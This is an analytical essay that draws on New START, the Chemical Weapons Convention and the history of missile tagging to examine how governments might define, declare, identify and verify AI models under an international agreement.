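# Unique identifiers and data exchanges in arms control as precedent for declaring AI models

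## What declarations and identifiers do in an arms control treaty

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and the states that sign them are often rivals that do not trust each other's claims. Many treaties therefore require each party to make a declaration, a formal statement of its holdings or activities that the treaty covers, and to accept checks on it. Some also require each party to mark items with a unique identifier, a number that is never reused, so that an inspector can tell one missile or bomber from all others. Since 2023, researchers have asked whether governments could apply the same methods to advanced AI models.

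### The cycle, and two treaties that followed it

The parties first define what the treaty covers, including the unit of account, which is what the treaty counts and may differ from the physical object it limits. They then identify the items by individual number where each can carry one, and otherwise by type, quantity or place. Each party submits a baseline declaration, the first full one, against which both sides measure later changes. It then keeps the record current through notifications, which report single events such as the move of a missile, and through data exchanges, in which the parties hand over complete, updated declarations on a fixed schedule. The other side checks this information with inspectors and with its own satellites and intelligence systems, known in treaties as national technical means. If the findings and the declaration disagree, the parties need an agreed forum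 to settle the mismatch.

New START, between the United States and Russia, is the fullest recent example. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave each side seven years to meet three limits: 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains the third limit as a guard against "break out", in which a side with many spare launchers quickly loads them and exceeds the limits. Both governments announced in 2018 that they had met all three. They extended the treaty by five years in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

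The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs it and has about 100 international civil servants to enforce it (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Because many of the relevant chemicals also have peaceful uses, the regime reaches well into civilian industry. States declare national totals for listed chemicals and the individual plant sites that make them (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). They declare quantities and plants rather than numbered items because a liquid can't carry a serial number. The convention may be the closer precedent for AI in one respect, since governments declare what private companies do.

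| Step | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Agreed definitions and counting rules | Definitions in Article II; lists ("schedules") of chemicals |
| Identify | A unique identifier on each missile and heavy bomber | Chemicals by schedule, plants by site |
| Declare | A shared database of types, numbers and locations | Initial declarations of weapons, chemicals and plants |
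| Update | The complete database every six months, with notifications in between | Annual declarations; yearly plans and reports on destruction |
| Check | National technical means and up to 18 inspections a year | OPCW inspections, including "challenge" inspections at the request of another party |
| Settle mismatches | A Bilateral Consultative Commission, due to meet at least twice a year | Consultations and fact-finding under Article IX |

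The New START column follows the U.S. Department of Defense's summary, which also lists confirming the absence of undeclared items as a purpose of the inspections. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, the protocol and technical annexes were as binding as the main text.

### Why a rival's statement is worth having

A declaration gives the other side a detailed statement to check against its own estimates, although a government that means to cheat can also lie in its declaration. The early US-Soviet agreements did not use declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that under some treaties the two sides simply watched each other's ready-to-use weapons by satellite, and presumably through spies. Each side could estimate the other's forces but had no detailed statement from the other to compare with that estimate.

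Under New START, the two sides exchanged lists of the number of warheads on individual missiles, which gave inspectors specific claims to check. An inspection team could pick one missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each protect a single warhead, while the host kept them under covers to hide their design. If the list gave three warheads and the team counted four, the team could tell that the declaration was false without knowing anything about the rest of the arsenal.

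A few inspections can test a declaration that covers hundreds of missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country had secretly loaded 40 of its 400 missiles with more warheads than it declared. Inspecting one missile at random would expose the violation one time in ten. New START allowed ten inspections a year at operational bases, and ten independent random picks would expose it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Without the lists, inspectors would have no declared numbers to compare their ten warhead counts with.

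A declaration also helps states interpret evidence that inspectors did not gather themselves. A satellite photograph of a missile outside any declared facility is evidence of a violation, but it would be hard to interpret if the state had declared nothing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if a party declines to cooperate with a check, other states can presume it has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

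Declarations and identifiers work best on the items a state has chosen to list. Inspectors distinguish the correctness of a declaration (whether what the state declared is true) from its completeness (whether the state declared everything it should have), and completeness is harder to verify. Baker's history recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not build them, long focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. In every such case the program either came to light or ended before it produced a weapon, and governments strengthened the system afterwards. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each treaty type, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, so their record is weak evidence of reliability.

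### What there is to declare about an AI model

For an AI model, the basic object is a set of files containing the weights, the numbers that training produces and that together make up the trained model. A large model has billions of them. Developers save the weights many times during training and later adjustment, and each saved state is a checkpoint. A release is a version that a developer puts into use, whether for customers or only inside the company. To answer requests, a computer loads the weights onto chips, and each set loaded and in use is a running copy. A popular release may have thousands of running copies at once. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and such models have open weights.

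The nearest thing to a serial number for an AI model is a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one number in a file gives a different hash. A hash therefore identifies a version of a model, so two copies of the same weights in different countries have the same hash, whereas each missile has its own number.

One difference between AI models and missiles is that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them with only storage and a network connection. Missiles come from factories, so a treaty can start tracking them there. New START covered each new missile from the moment it left the production facility, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its plant at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*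 that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the verifier has to know every place where the model runs. They see promise in combining security strong enough to keep weights inside a data center with close monitoring of that data center. This approach cannot work once a developer has published the weights.

AI models also change more often than missiles. A missile on a six-monthly list is normally the same missile six months later. A developer may adjust a model repeatedly in that time, and each adjustment produces new weights and a new hash, even if the model's behavior barely changes. Rules for AI may also become outdated faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 protocols still largely hold because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed since, but they put the cycle for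 AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months.

### Who has proposed the precedent

Baker's 2023 study is the most detailed history written with AI in mind. It covers non-proliferation treaties, US-Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those states managed in the nuclear case, given enough preparation. For example, data center locations may be sensitive, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker also notes that all of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI that governments can extend later. Baker acknowledges that states would probably accept a smaller burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, since AI security ranked low among their priorities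 at the time.

That study concerns rules on training models with very large numbers of specialized chips, and the two later reports also rely more on chips than on any list of models. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper from the research organization RAND, divide verification into checking the declared uses of large-scale computing and ruling out undeclared ones, which is the long-standing distinction between correctness and completeness. They propose six layers of checks, several of which depend on technology that nobody has yet built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart combine self-reporting with inspection. In one of their schemes, a data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and verifiers test whether the registry leaves enough unexplained chip time for a forbidden training run. This kind of comparison is called compute accounting, where "compute" means computing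 power.

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University gathered about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students to work on its treaty datasets for two days. *Research Sprint* (2026), the Centre's announcement for applicants, lists among its questions whether rigorous verification deters states from joining treaties or builds trust. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by its successor, New START, at 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scored 18.82. The exact scores deserve little confidence because the team chose the weights for its six variables, but the gap between the extremes is wide. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores more to political symmetry between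 Washington and Moscow than to the danger of the weapons. They think reporting duties could transfer to frontier models (the most capable ones), but that deep access to systems or training data would be much harder to implement and justify.

Other teams from the same sprint disagreed about where to begin. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, and doubt that bilateral exchanges will be enough. They also warn that the analogy is weakest on dual use, because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian purpose. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, would start with oversight of AI labs by individual governments while laying the groundwork for international institutions. These papers came out of a two-day exercise and are useful for their data and questions, but they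 are not draft treaty text.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The precedent, New START, has expired. *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) reports that its expiry left Washington and Moscow with no binding limits on their arsenals, and that Trump wants China in any successor treaty. Beijing has repeatedly refused, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). The news in December was modest but slightly more hopeful. China, Russia and the United States are to discuss nuclear risk reduction, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

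After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which matches closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither commitment obliges either country to declare its models. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

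The incident channel resembles one part of New START, whose parties sent notifications and data through dedicated Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. But those messages mostly reported ordinary, lawful events, such as a missile moving between bases, and each one updated a record that both sides already held. A message about an AI incident would have no such record to update, and might concern a model the receiving government had never heard of. If the two countries ever agreed to exchange declarations, the channel could perhaps carry them.

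Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. Such a rule would not require a list of models, because it concerns who takes part in a decision.

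The British proposal comes closest to a reporting duty. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. Under one of the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would be open about known risks and quick to report incidents. That duty would fall on companies and concern risks and incidents, so a government could sign the compact as described without declaring any models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China on board. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

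## Deciding what counts as one declared item

Before two governments can exchange lists of missiles, they have to agree on what counts as one missile. The definition isn't obvious, because missiles travel in pieces, sit inside closed tubes and carry different loads. New START's negotiators wrote rules for these cases, which the US government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A treaty on AI models would need similar rules, but there would be fewer physical facts to base them on.

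### Missiles, canisters and warheads

All existing American missile types under New START were transported in stages, sections that each have their own engine. The parties counted each first stage as one missile, even by itself, and did not count the other stages. Other missiles left the factory assembled inside a launch canister, a tube used for transport, storage and firing. The parties presumed that such a canister held a missile from the time it first left the plant where it was loaded until the owner launched the missile or removed it for elimination. Canisters that held training models or were on static display were exempt. The presumption meant that a government could not lower its count simply by saying that some of its canisters were empty.

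In New START, "warhead" is a unit of account and does not refer to a physical object. For missiles, the number of warheads was the number of re-entry vehicles actually mounted on deployed missiles, including any that carried conventional explosives. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, even though some American bombers could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Neither the United States nor Russia keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so a count of loaded weapons would have come to zero. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* calls the figure of one arbitrary.

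Earlier treaties had used other units. Under START I, signed in 1991, each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied by a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, usually the most ever tested on it. Satellites could do much of that counting, but the totals could be far from the actual number of warheads. The United States had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional weapons without removing their missile compartments. START I still counted each submarine as carrying 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, which added 768 nonexistent warheads to the total. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no counting rules. The United States included bomber weapons stored near the aircraft and Russia included none, so their totals measured different things.

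### When a changed missile became a new type

Governments modify missiles over the decades they keep them, and the treaty had to separate an altered missile from a new one. A missile was a new type if it differed from every type already declared in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant in any stage
- the length of the first stage, or of the assembled missile without its front section, by more than 3 percent
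- the diameter of the first stage, by more than 3 percent

The 3 percent figure came from the tolerance the parties allowed for measurements at inspections. If an inspector's measurement fell within 3 percent of the declared dimension, the parties treated the declaration as confirmed. With a lower threshold, inspectors could have mistaken measurement error for a new type.

Each missile had to match the declared types, not just the previous model, so a government could not avoid the threshold by making several small changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a declared type has a first stage 10 meters long. A modified missile with a 10.29-meter stage is still the old type. If the government later adds another 29 centimeters, the stage is 10.58 meters long, 5.8 percent above the declared figure, and the missile is a new type.

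Three further terms covered smaller or earlier changes. A variant was a group of missiles or bombers within one type that the owner declared separately because the other side could tell them apart. A version was a similar subdivision for mobile launchers. A prototype was a missile of a new type with no more than 20 launches and no deployed launchers. Prototypes did not count toward the treaty's main limits, which left a government free to alter or cancel a program. But the owner had to give each prototype an identifier and report its movements.

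The new-type test leaves out much of what makes a missile dangerous. A missile with a far more accurate guidance system in the same casing would have stayed in its old type. But inspectors could apply the test with measuring equipment at an exhibition, where one side showed the other a new weapon, and the owner did not have to reveal what was inside.

Definitions based on form can also miss new weapons. A "mobile launcher" in New START had to sit on a self-propelled device, and some critics pointed out that a railway car is not self-propelled. Others answered that the treaty's broader definition of a missile launcher, any device intended to hold and launch a long-range land-based missile, would cover it anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), an earlier edition of the same report, describes a larger gap: Russian officials maintained that some of their new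 strategic weapons did not count because they met neither the definition of a deployed missile launcher nor that of a heavy bomber. The officials accepted that the Avangard, a maneuvering warhead carrier that rides on a ballistic missile, did count, and showed it to American inspectors. For new kinds of weapons, the treaty gave the parties only a right to raise concerns in their joint commission.

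### Entering and leaving the account

Each kind of item entered the account at an event the other side had some chance of seeing, and left it through a step that was hard to undo or that the other side could inspect.

| Item | Starts to count when | Stops counting when the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-fueled missile | It first leaves the factory | Launches it, fires its first stage on a test stand, blows up the first-stage motor, or empties the motor and then cuts, crushes or holes the casing |
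| Missile silo | Workers first fit and close its door | Digs it out to 8 meters, blows it up to 6 meters, fills it in, or uses another method of its own |
| Submarine launch tube | The shipyard launches the submarine | Removes the hatches and related parts, or converts the tube so that it cannot launch a missile |
| Heavy bomber | The airframe first leaves the building where workers assembled it | Cuts off a wing or the tail, cuts the body in two, or converts the aircraft so that it cannot use nuclear weapons |

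The destruction rules were specific because a careless cut might be repairable. A bomber's owner had to cut it away from the assembly joints, because a mechanic could bolt together parts that had been separated at a joint. If a crew burned out a missile's propellant, it then had to cut the empty casing in half or make a hole in it at least a meter wide. Owners normally left the pieces in the open for 30 or 60 days so that satellites could photograph them, and the other side could also inspect many of them.

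Most American removals in 2024 happened through firing. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists six Minuteman III land-based missiles, of which three were test-launched, two were fired in static tests and one went through the elimination procedure. It also lists eight "Trident II SLBM first stages", four of them burned on test stands. Under the counting rule, each first stage counted as a whole submarine-launched missile.

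### The conversions Russia could not confirm

Conversion caused the trouble because a converted launcher or bomber still exists. New START allowed a government to remove one from the limits by making it incapable of using nuclear weapons, in a way the other side could confirm. START I had been much stricter. To stop a submarine's tubes from counting, the owner had to remove the whole missile section or cut away the tubes and the hull around them. New START's drafters relaxed this rule to save money, after Russia and others had complained about the cost.

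In February 2018, both sides announced that they had met the limits. But according to TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*, Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that Washington had stopped counting 56 Trident launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers after a conversion that Russia "cannot confirm". The ministry also objected that Washington had relabelled four silos as "training siloes", a category the treaty does not contain.

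Russia's objection covered enough launchers to determine whether the United States was within the treaty limit of 800. One U.S. State Department data table lists 454 land-based launchers, 280 submarine tubes and 66 nuclear-equipped bombers, for a total of exactly 800. It lists the 41 converted B-52Hs in a separate row outside that total. If Russia was right on every point, the true total was 901.

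According to an analysis on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), the Americans had apparently disabled four tubes on each of 14 submarines by removing the gas generators, which push the missile out, and bolting the covers shut. A shipyard could reverse both steps. The United States argued that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. Russia relied on the clause that the other party must be able to confirm the result. The analyst first sided largely with Russia, but softened that view after finding that the protocol allowed removal of a gas generator as a conversion procedure. The analyst leaned toward the American position on the silos, because a training silo that cannot launch a missile is hardly a "full-scale" launcher, although START I had counted the same four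 silos.

The treaty's wording made this dispute hard to resolve. A party could ask for a demonstration of a conversion procedure, but according to the Congressional Research Service it had no right to reject the procedure. Russia had a right to confirm a conversion, but the treaty did not say what would happen if it remained unconvinced. The two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement but never issued one. Russia's ambassador said in 2019 that Moscow would not discuss extending the treaty until Washington dealt with the complaint. Russia agreed to extend it in 2021 anyway, and repeated the complaint that May, as The New Daily (2021) reported.

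Later American planning partly supports Russia's worry. A commission set up by Congress recommended in 2023 that the United States plan to convert some B-52Hs back to a nuclear role and open the closed submarine tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. The Air Force estimated that restoring the bombers would cost $4.5 million, a tiny sum by military standards, according to Albon's (2024) *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*. Neither plan breached the treaty, but both show that the conversions mainly delayed a return to nuclear use. The American argument also depended on Russian inspectors being able to check the tubes. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed, and the right to hold them ended when the treaty expired.

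### Four possible units for AI

An AI treaty could define a declared item in at least four ways: as a weights file, a release, a family of models built on one training run, or a deployed service. New START used more than one unit, since its three limits applied to different things. The right choice depends on which duty the parties want to attach to the unit and how easily a developer could split one entry into several or combine several into one.

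The weights file is the closest match to a missile as an object, and it suits custody rules, such as requirements to keep it encrypted, hold it only at listed data centers, and not transfer it abroad. But it works badly as a unit for counting. Developers often store a large model as many separate files, so a treaty would need its own version of the first-stage rule to settle which files make up one model. Developers also produce near-duplicates for ordinary reasons, such as compressing weights so that a model costs less to run, or making adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model for a particular use. Even without any deception, a list might contain thousands of entries for what is essentially one model. A dishonest developer could hide an important file in such a list, change a few numbers so that a banned file no longer matches its recorded hash, or declare one base file and leave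 dozens of its adapters undeclared.

Counting each release as one item suits duties that arise when people start to use a model, such as testing it beforehand or reporting incidents afterwards. A developer could split a release by offering the same weights under several product names, perhaps to keep each one below a threshold for the number of users. It could merge releases even more easily, by replacing the weights and keeping the name. Companies do this for innocent reasons, such as fixing a fault. Deciding when a release begins is harder. If the treaty counted only public launches, a developer could use a powerful model internally for years and call it unfinished. The treaty could instead set a numerical limit, like New START's limit of 20 launches for a prototype. A model could count as a prototype until it had used a fixed amount of chip time in tests, or until the company's own staff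 began to rely on it for ordinary work.

If the declared item is a family, one entry covers every model that descends from the same large training run. This suits rules on training itself, such as advance notice of a big run or a ceiling on its computing power, and it keeps the list short. But a developer can keep adding training to old weights until the result is far more capable than the model it declared, and still report a single family. It can also divide one run into segments, each below the reporting threshold. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, is a borderline case even for an honest developer, because the new model may inherit much of the old one's ability without containing any of its weights. A treaty could reasonably count the two models as one family or two, but it has to specify which.

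A service is what customers use, such as a chatbot. Rules about safeguards, access and monitoring belong at this level. However, a service need not correspond to a single model. Software may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model, so one declared service can conceal a model that handles only a few requests. Hundreds of companies may also build services on the same model. Declaring services does capture changes that the other units miss, because a developer can make a system more capable without changing its weights, by connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing time for each answer.

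The parties could partly offset these weaknesses by using several units together. A declaration could list each model family and its releases, and record each release's services and a hash of its weights. If a developer split a release into five product names, the same hash would appear five times. If it swapped the weights behind one name, an inspector who compared the running model with the entry would find a mismatch. I doubt any single unit could do as well, but this arrangement still depends on inspectors being able to make that comparison.

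### When a changed model is a new model

Two laws already deal with this question, in different ways. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the first and usually biggest stage of training. Anything the original developer does to the model after that, before or after launch, counts as part of the same model. If another company modifies the model, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, the company takes on the duties of a provider. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the act's own thresholds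 instead.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Counting these later operations makes it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing the training into steps. But the act as signed does not define "substantially modified", so the developer makes the first judgment about whether a change needs a new report.

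Verifiers could not check either test the way they could check New START's new-type rule. Russian inspectors could measure an American missile themselves, but the figure for the compute behind a modification comes from the developer's own records. Compute accounting might give outsiders a rough estimate. If that estimate could be off by half in either direction, it could not reliably separate a modification at 25 percent of the original compute from one at 40 percent, which fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. New START's drafters set their threshold to match the accuracy of the measurement, and an AI treaty could do the same once its drafters knew how accurate compute estimates were.

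Compute is also an imperfect guide to what has changed. A developer can strip a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training, far below a third of the original compute. The European rule for original developers is even looser, because no amount of later work counts as creating a new model. That is sensible in a law whose duties continue throughout a model's life, but on a treaty list it would let one entry cover years of growth in capability. The term "substantially modified" could cover both cases, but two rival governments would probably interpret it differently, much as Washington and Moscow did with "confirm".

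The nearest equivalents of a missile's length are a model's architecture and its number of weights, which an inspector with access to the files could check. These checks would identify a model built from scratch but miss one that the developer had only trained further. Scores on agreed tests are closer to what governments care about. The parties could declare a new model whenever a score moved by more than the normal variation between repeated runs. They could compare each update with the declared release, so that a series of small changes would count once they added up to a large enough difference. Unlike a missile's length, however, a score can be manipulated, because a developer could train a model to do worse on a test the developer knew was coming.

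### Taking a model off the list

When a developer deletes a model's weights in front of an inspector, the inspector learns only that this copy is gone. Cutting a missile's first stage in half proves more, because the owner cannot have made a second stage from it, and inspectors already know from the account how many the factory produced. Deleting weights doesn't show whether undeclared copies exist. A backup on a few storage drives would be enough to restore the model, and deletion leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph.

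New START's other ways of removing an item from the count suit AI models no better. A missile lost in an accident left the count, but when thieves copy a model, both they and its owner have it. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability resembles converting a bomber, because the object remains, and further training may restore the ability, possibly at low cost. A treaty that allowed such conversions would have to state whether they must be irreversible, what evidence the other side could demand, and how to count the model if that side remained unconvinced.

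Withdrawal from service is easier to see than deletion because customers notice when a model is no longer available, although they cannot tell whether the company still runs it internally. A treaty could therefore move a withdrawn model to a separate part of the list and keep it there indefinitely, with its hash and the places where the developer still stores it. The developer would have fewer duties, but any later discovery of the weights at an unlisted site would itself be a violation. New START treated missiles that were not on launchers similarly. It did not limit their number but allowed them only at declared kinds of sites, so a missile found anywhere else was a breach. Listing storage sites would not work for open weights, because the developer no longer controls where the copies are.

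## Giving each item an identifier

Even after two governments agree on what counts as one missile, an inspector who finds a missile still has to work out whether its owner declared it, and counting alone won't settle that. Suppose inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The owner may have 120 missiles, or as few as 50 if some were moved between visits. Inspecting every site on the same day would give a true total, but it would also reveal where every weapon was at that moment, which would help a state planning a surprise attack. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, a 1989 study by Fetter and Garwin, gives this example and proposes marking the weapons instead.

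### A limit as a ban on untagged weapons

A complete ban on a type of missile is easier to check than a limit, because a limit leaves some missiles legal, so seeing one doesn't prove a violation. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their intermediate-range land-based missiles, so seeing one after the deadline would prove a violation.

Fetter and Garwin proposed making exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons and attaching one to each. In effect, this would turn a numerical limit into a ban on untagged weapons. A single untagged weapon would be direct evidence of a violation, whether an inspector, a satellite or a citizen of the offending country saw it. The inspector would not need to know the total or where the other weapons were.

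Such a system has three essential parts:

- as many tags as there are allowed weapons
- a way to tie each tag to one particular weapon
- a procedure for checking that a tag is genuine

If the number of tags is wrong, the limit is wrong. If tags are not securely tied to particular weapons, the owner can move a few tags to whichever weapons the inspectors are about to see. A permanent tag on a tank's fender would be little use, because a crew could unbolt the fender and move it with one tank after another into a hidden warehouse. A tag on the turret is better, because the turret is a large part of the tank's value and hard to remove or conceal. If inspectors cannot check that a tag is genuine, the owner can print more.

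Fetter and Garwin added that a tag must not help the other side find the weapon, as a radio beacon would, or reveal anything beyond what the treaty requires. It must also survive heat, vibration and rough handling, and rarely raise false alarms, because frequent ones would help a cheater hide a violation. They thought it acceptable for a tag to cost a few percent of the weapon's price.

They expected tags to stop an owner from mixing secret weapons with legal ones, but not to find hidden stockpiles. A cheater would have to build a separate hidden system for storage, repair, testing and training, so more people would know about the violation and an accident could expose it. They also doubted that an inspector would ever catch an untagged missile in person, since a guilty government would find an excuse to delay or refuse the visit. The other side would then have to act on the refusal, which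 could be awkward if the world had come to regard a missing tag as the only real proof.

Tagging also depends on clear definitions. Fetter and Garwin imagined a limit on soldiers in Central Europe, with an identity card and thumbprint for each one. An inspector might meet an armed person in uniform who had no card, and the host might explain that this was a police officer or a customs agent. Fetter and Garwin conclude, "Tagging cannot remedy imprecise definitions of what is controlled by an agreement." Similarly, if a treaty on AI models does not specify whether an adapter counts as part of a model or as a separate model, finding an unlisted adapter on a server would not prove a violation.

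### The American search for a secure tag

The United States spent years trying to build a tag that met these conditions. Negotiations on START I opened in 1982. In the mid-1980s, according to Fuller's *US START TID Development Program* (2006), the Department of Energy hired Sandia National Laboratories to develop a tag for the first stages of missiles. Fuller managed the department's part of the work in the early 1990s.

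In Sandia's design, the reflective particle tag, a technician mixes flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, into a clear plastic and applies the mixture to the missile's surface. The flakes set at random positions and angles. A reading device lights the patch from 20 directions in turn and photographs the pattern of glints each time. At a later inspection, the device takes new pictures and a computer calculates how closely they match the originals. A counterfeiter would have to set each flake at the right place and angle. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a contractor's report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, records that American officials demonstrated the system to the Soviet delegation in 1989.

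Around that time, another American laboratory defeated an early version of the tag in a test for the military's Joint Staff. Fuller suspects that embarrassment over this failure helped bring in the generous funding that followed. Seven laboratories took part in the larger program, which often paid one laboratory to develop a design and another to attack it. The designers assumed that a cheater would have an unlimited budget and that no inspectors would be permanently on site. They also assumed that both sides would know exactly how the tag worked, so its security could not depend on a hidden feature. Fetter and Garwin had been more willing to use secret features against counterfeiters, though they recognized that the missile's owner might suspect spying.

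The laboratories tried loops of optical fiber, electronic chips, and castings of a surface examined under an electron microscope. Several designs that relied on random surface features did not hold up well in field conditions. By 1992 the government's review group had accepted two tags, an improved reflective particle tag and an ultrasonic tag that needed no added material because it scanned the random structure of the missile casing itself. The effort had cost about $30 million over six years.

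Accounts differ on how ready the ultrasonic tag was. Fuller writes that the Defense Department prepared both designs for deployment. Hill and colleagues report that the ultrasonic scanner was very sensitive to its exact position and rejected genuine matches more often than the testers wanted, and that the laboratory that developed it recommended shelving the system. Their account is probably more reliable here, since they ran the tests and wrote soon afterwards. The reflective particle tag went through extensive testing, and the agency put ten working prototypes into storage.

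START I, signed in July 1991, used neither design. It settled for identifiers that Fuller describes as "host supplied, host applied". The inspected side made the number and put it on the missile, and the inspectors had a right to read it. Fuller was never told the full reasoning, but he finds it plausible that one or both governments judged the secure tags too complicated or too intrusive. He adds that the reason may have been political convenience.

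Research on tags continued for other uses. *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, describes a later version of the reflective particle tag with a strip of binary code through the middle, which gives inspectors both a number and a pattern that is hard to forge. Sandia has also revived its idea of a "buddy tag", which the owner keeps near a warhead without attaching it. When inspectors announce a visit at short notice, the owner must produce one buddy tag for each warhead at the site, and a motion sensor inside each tag shows whether anyone has brought it in since the announcement. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues built a prototype, described in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (2017). Their design does not link each tag to a particular weapon, and relies instead on a count at a site where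 movement has stopped.

### New START's serial numbers

START I required identifiers only on missiles for mobile launchers, which were harder for satellites to count than missiles in fixed silos. The identifier was the missile's production number or a copy of it, according to the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. For missiles that left the factory after the treaty was signed, the owner had to put a number on the first stage and on the launch canister, and tell the other side which stage belonged with which canister.

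New START kept the plain number and extended it to every long-range land-based missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, whether old or newly built. The rules take up only seven paragraphs of the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*.

| Item | Where the owner applied the number | Where the owner repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile kept in a launch canister | First stage | On the canister |
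| Missile kept assembled without a canister, or in stages | First stage | On any container that held it |
| Missile in a silo or on a mobile launcher | First stage | On the launcher or near it |
| Missile in a submarine | First stage | On the launch tube |
| Heavy bomber | The aircraft itself | Nowhere else |

The copies mattered because inspectors could not see a first stage inside a closed canister or silo, and neither side wanted to take a missile out just to read its number. Each owner applied identifiers with its own technology and chose the size of the characters. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers as their identifiers, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. An owner could not change an identifier after applying and reporting it.

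Inspectors had the right to read the number from a place their escort chose, and the number had to be visible from there. At an operational base, they could read the identifiers of the missile they had picked for a warhead count, any bomber they had picked, and every missile at the site that was not on a launcher. At other declared sites, they could read the identifiers of all missiles in storage and of eliminated solid-fueled missiles, with an exception for missiles in certain test launchers.

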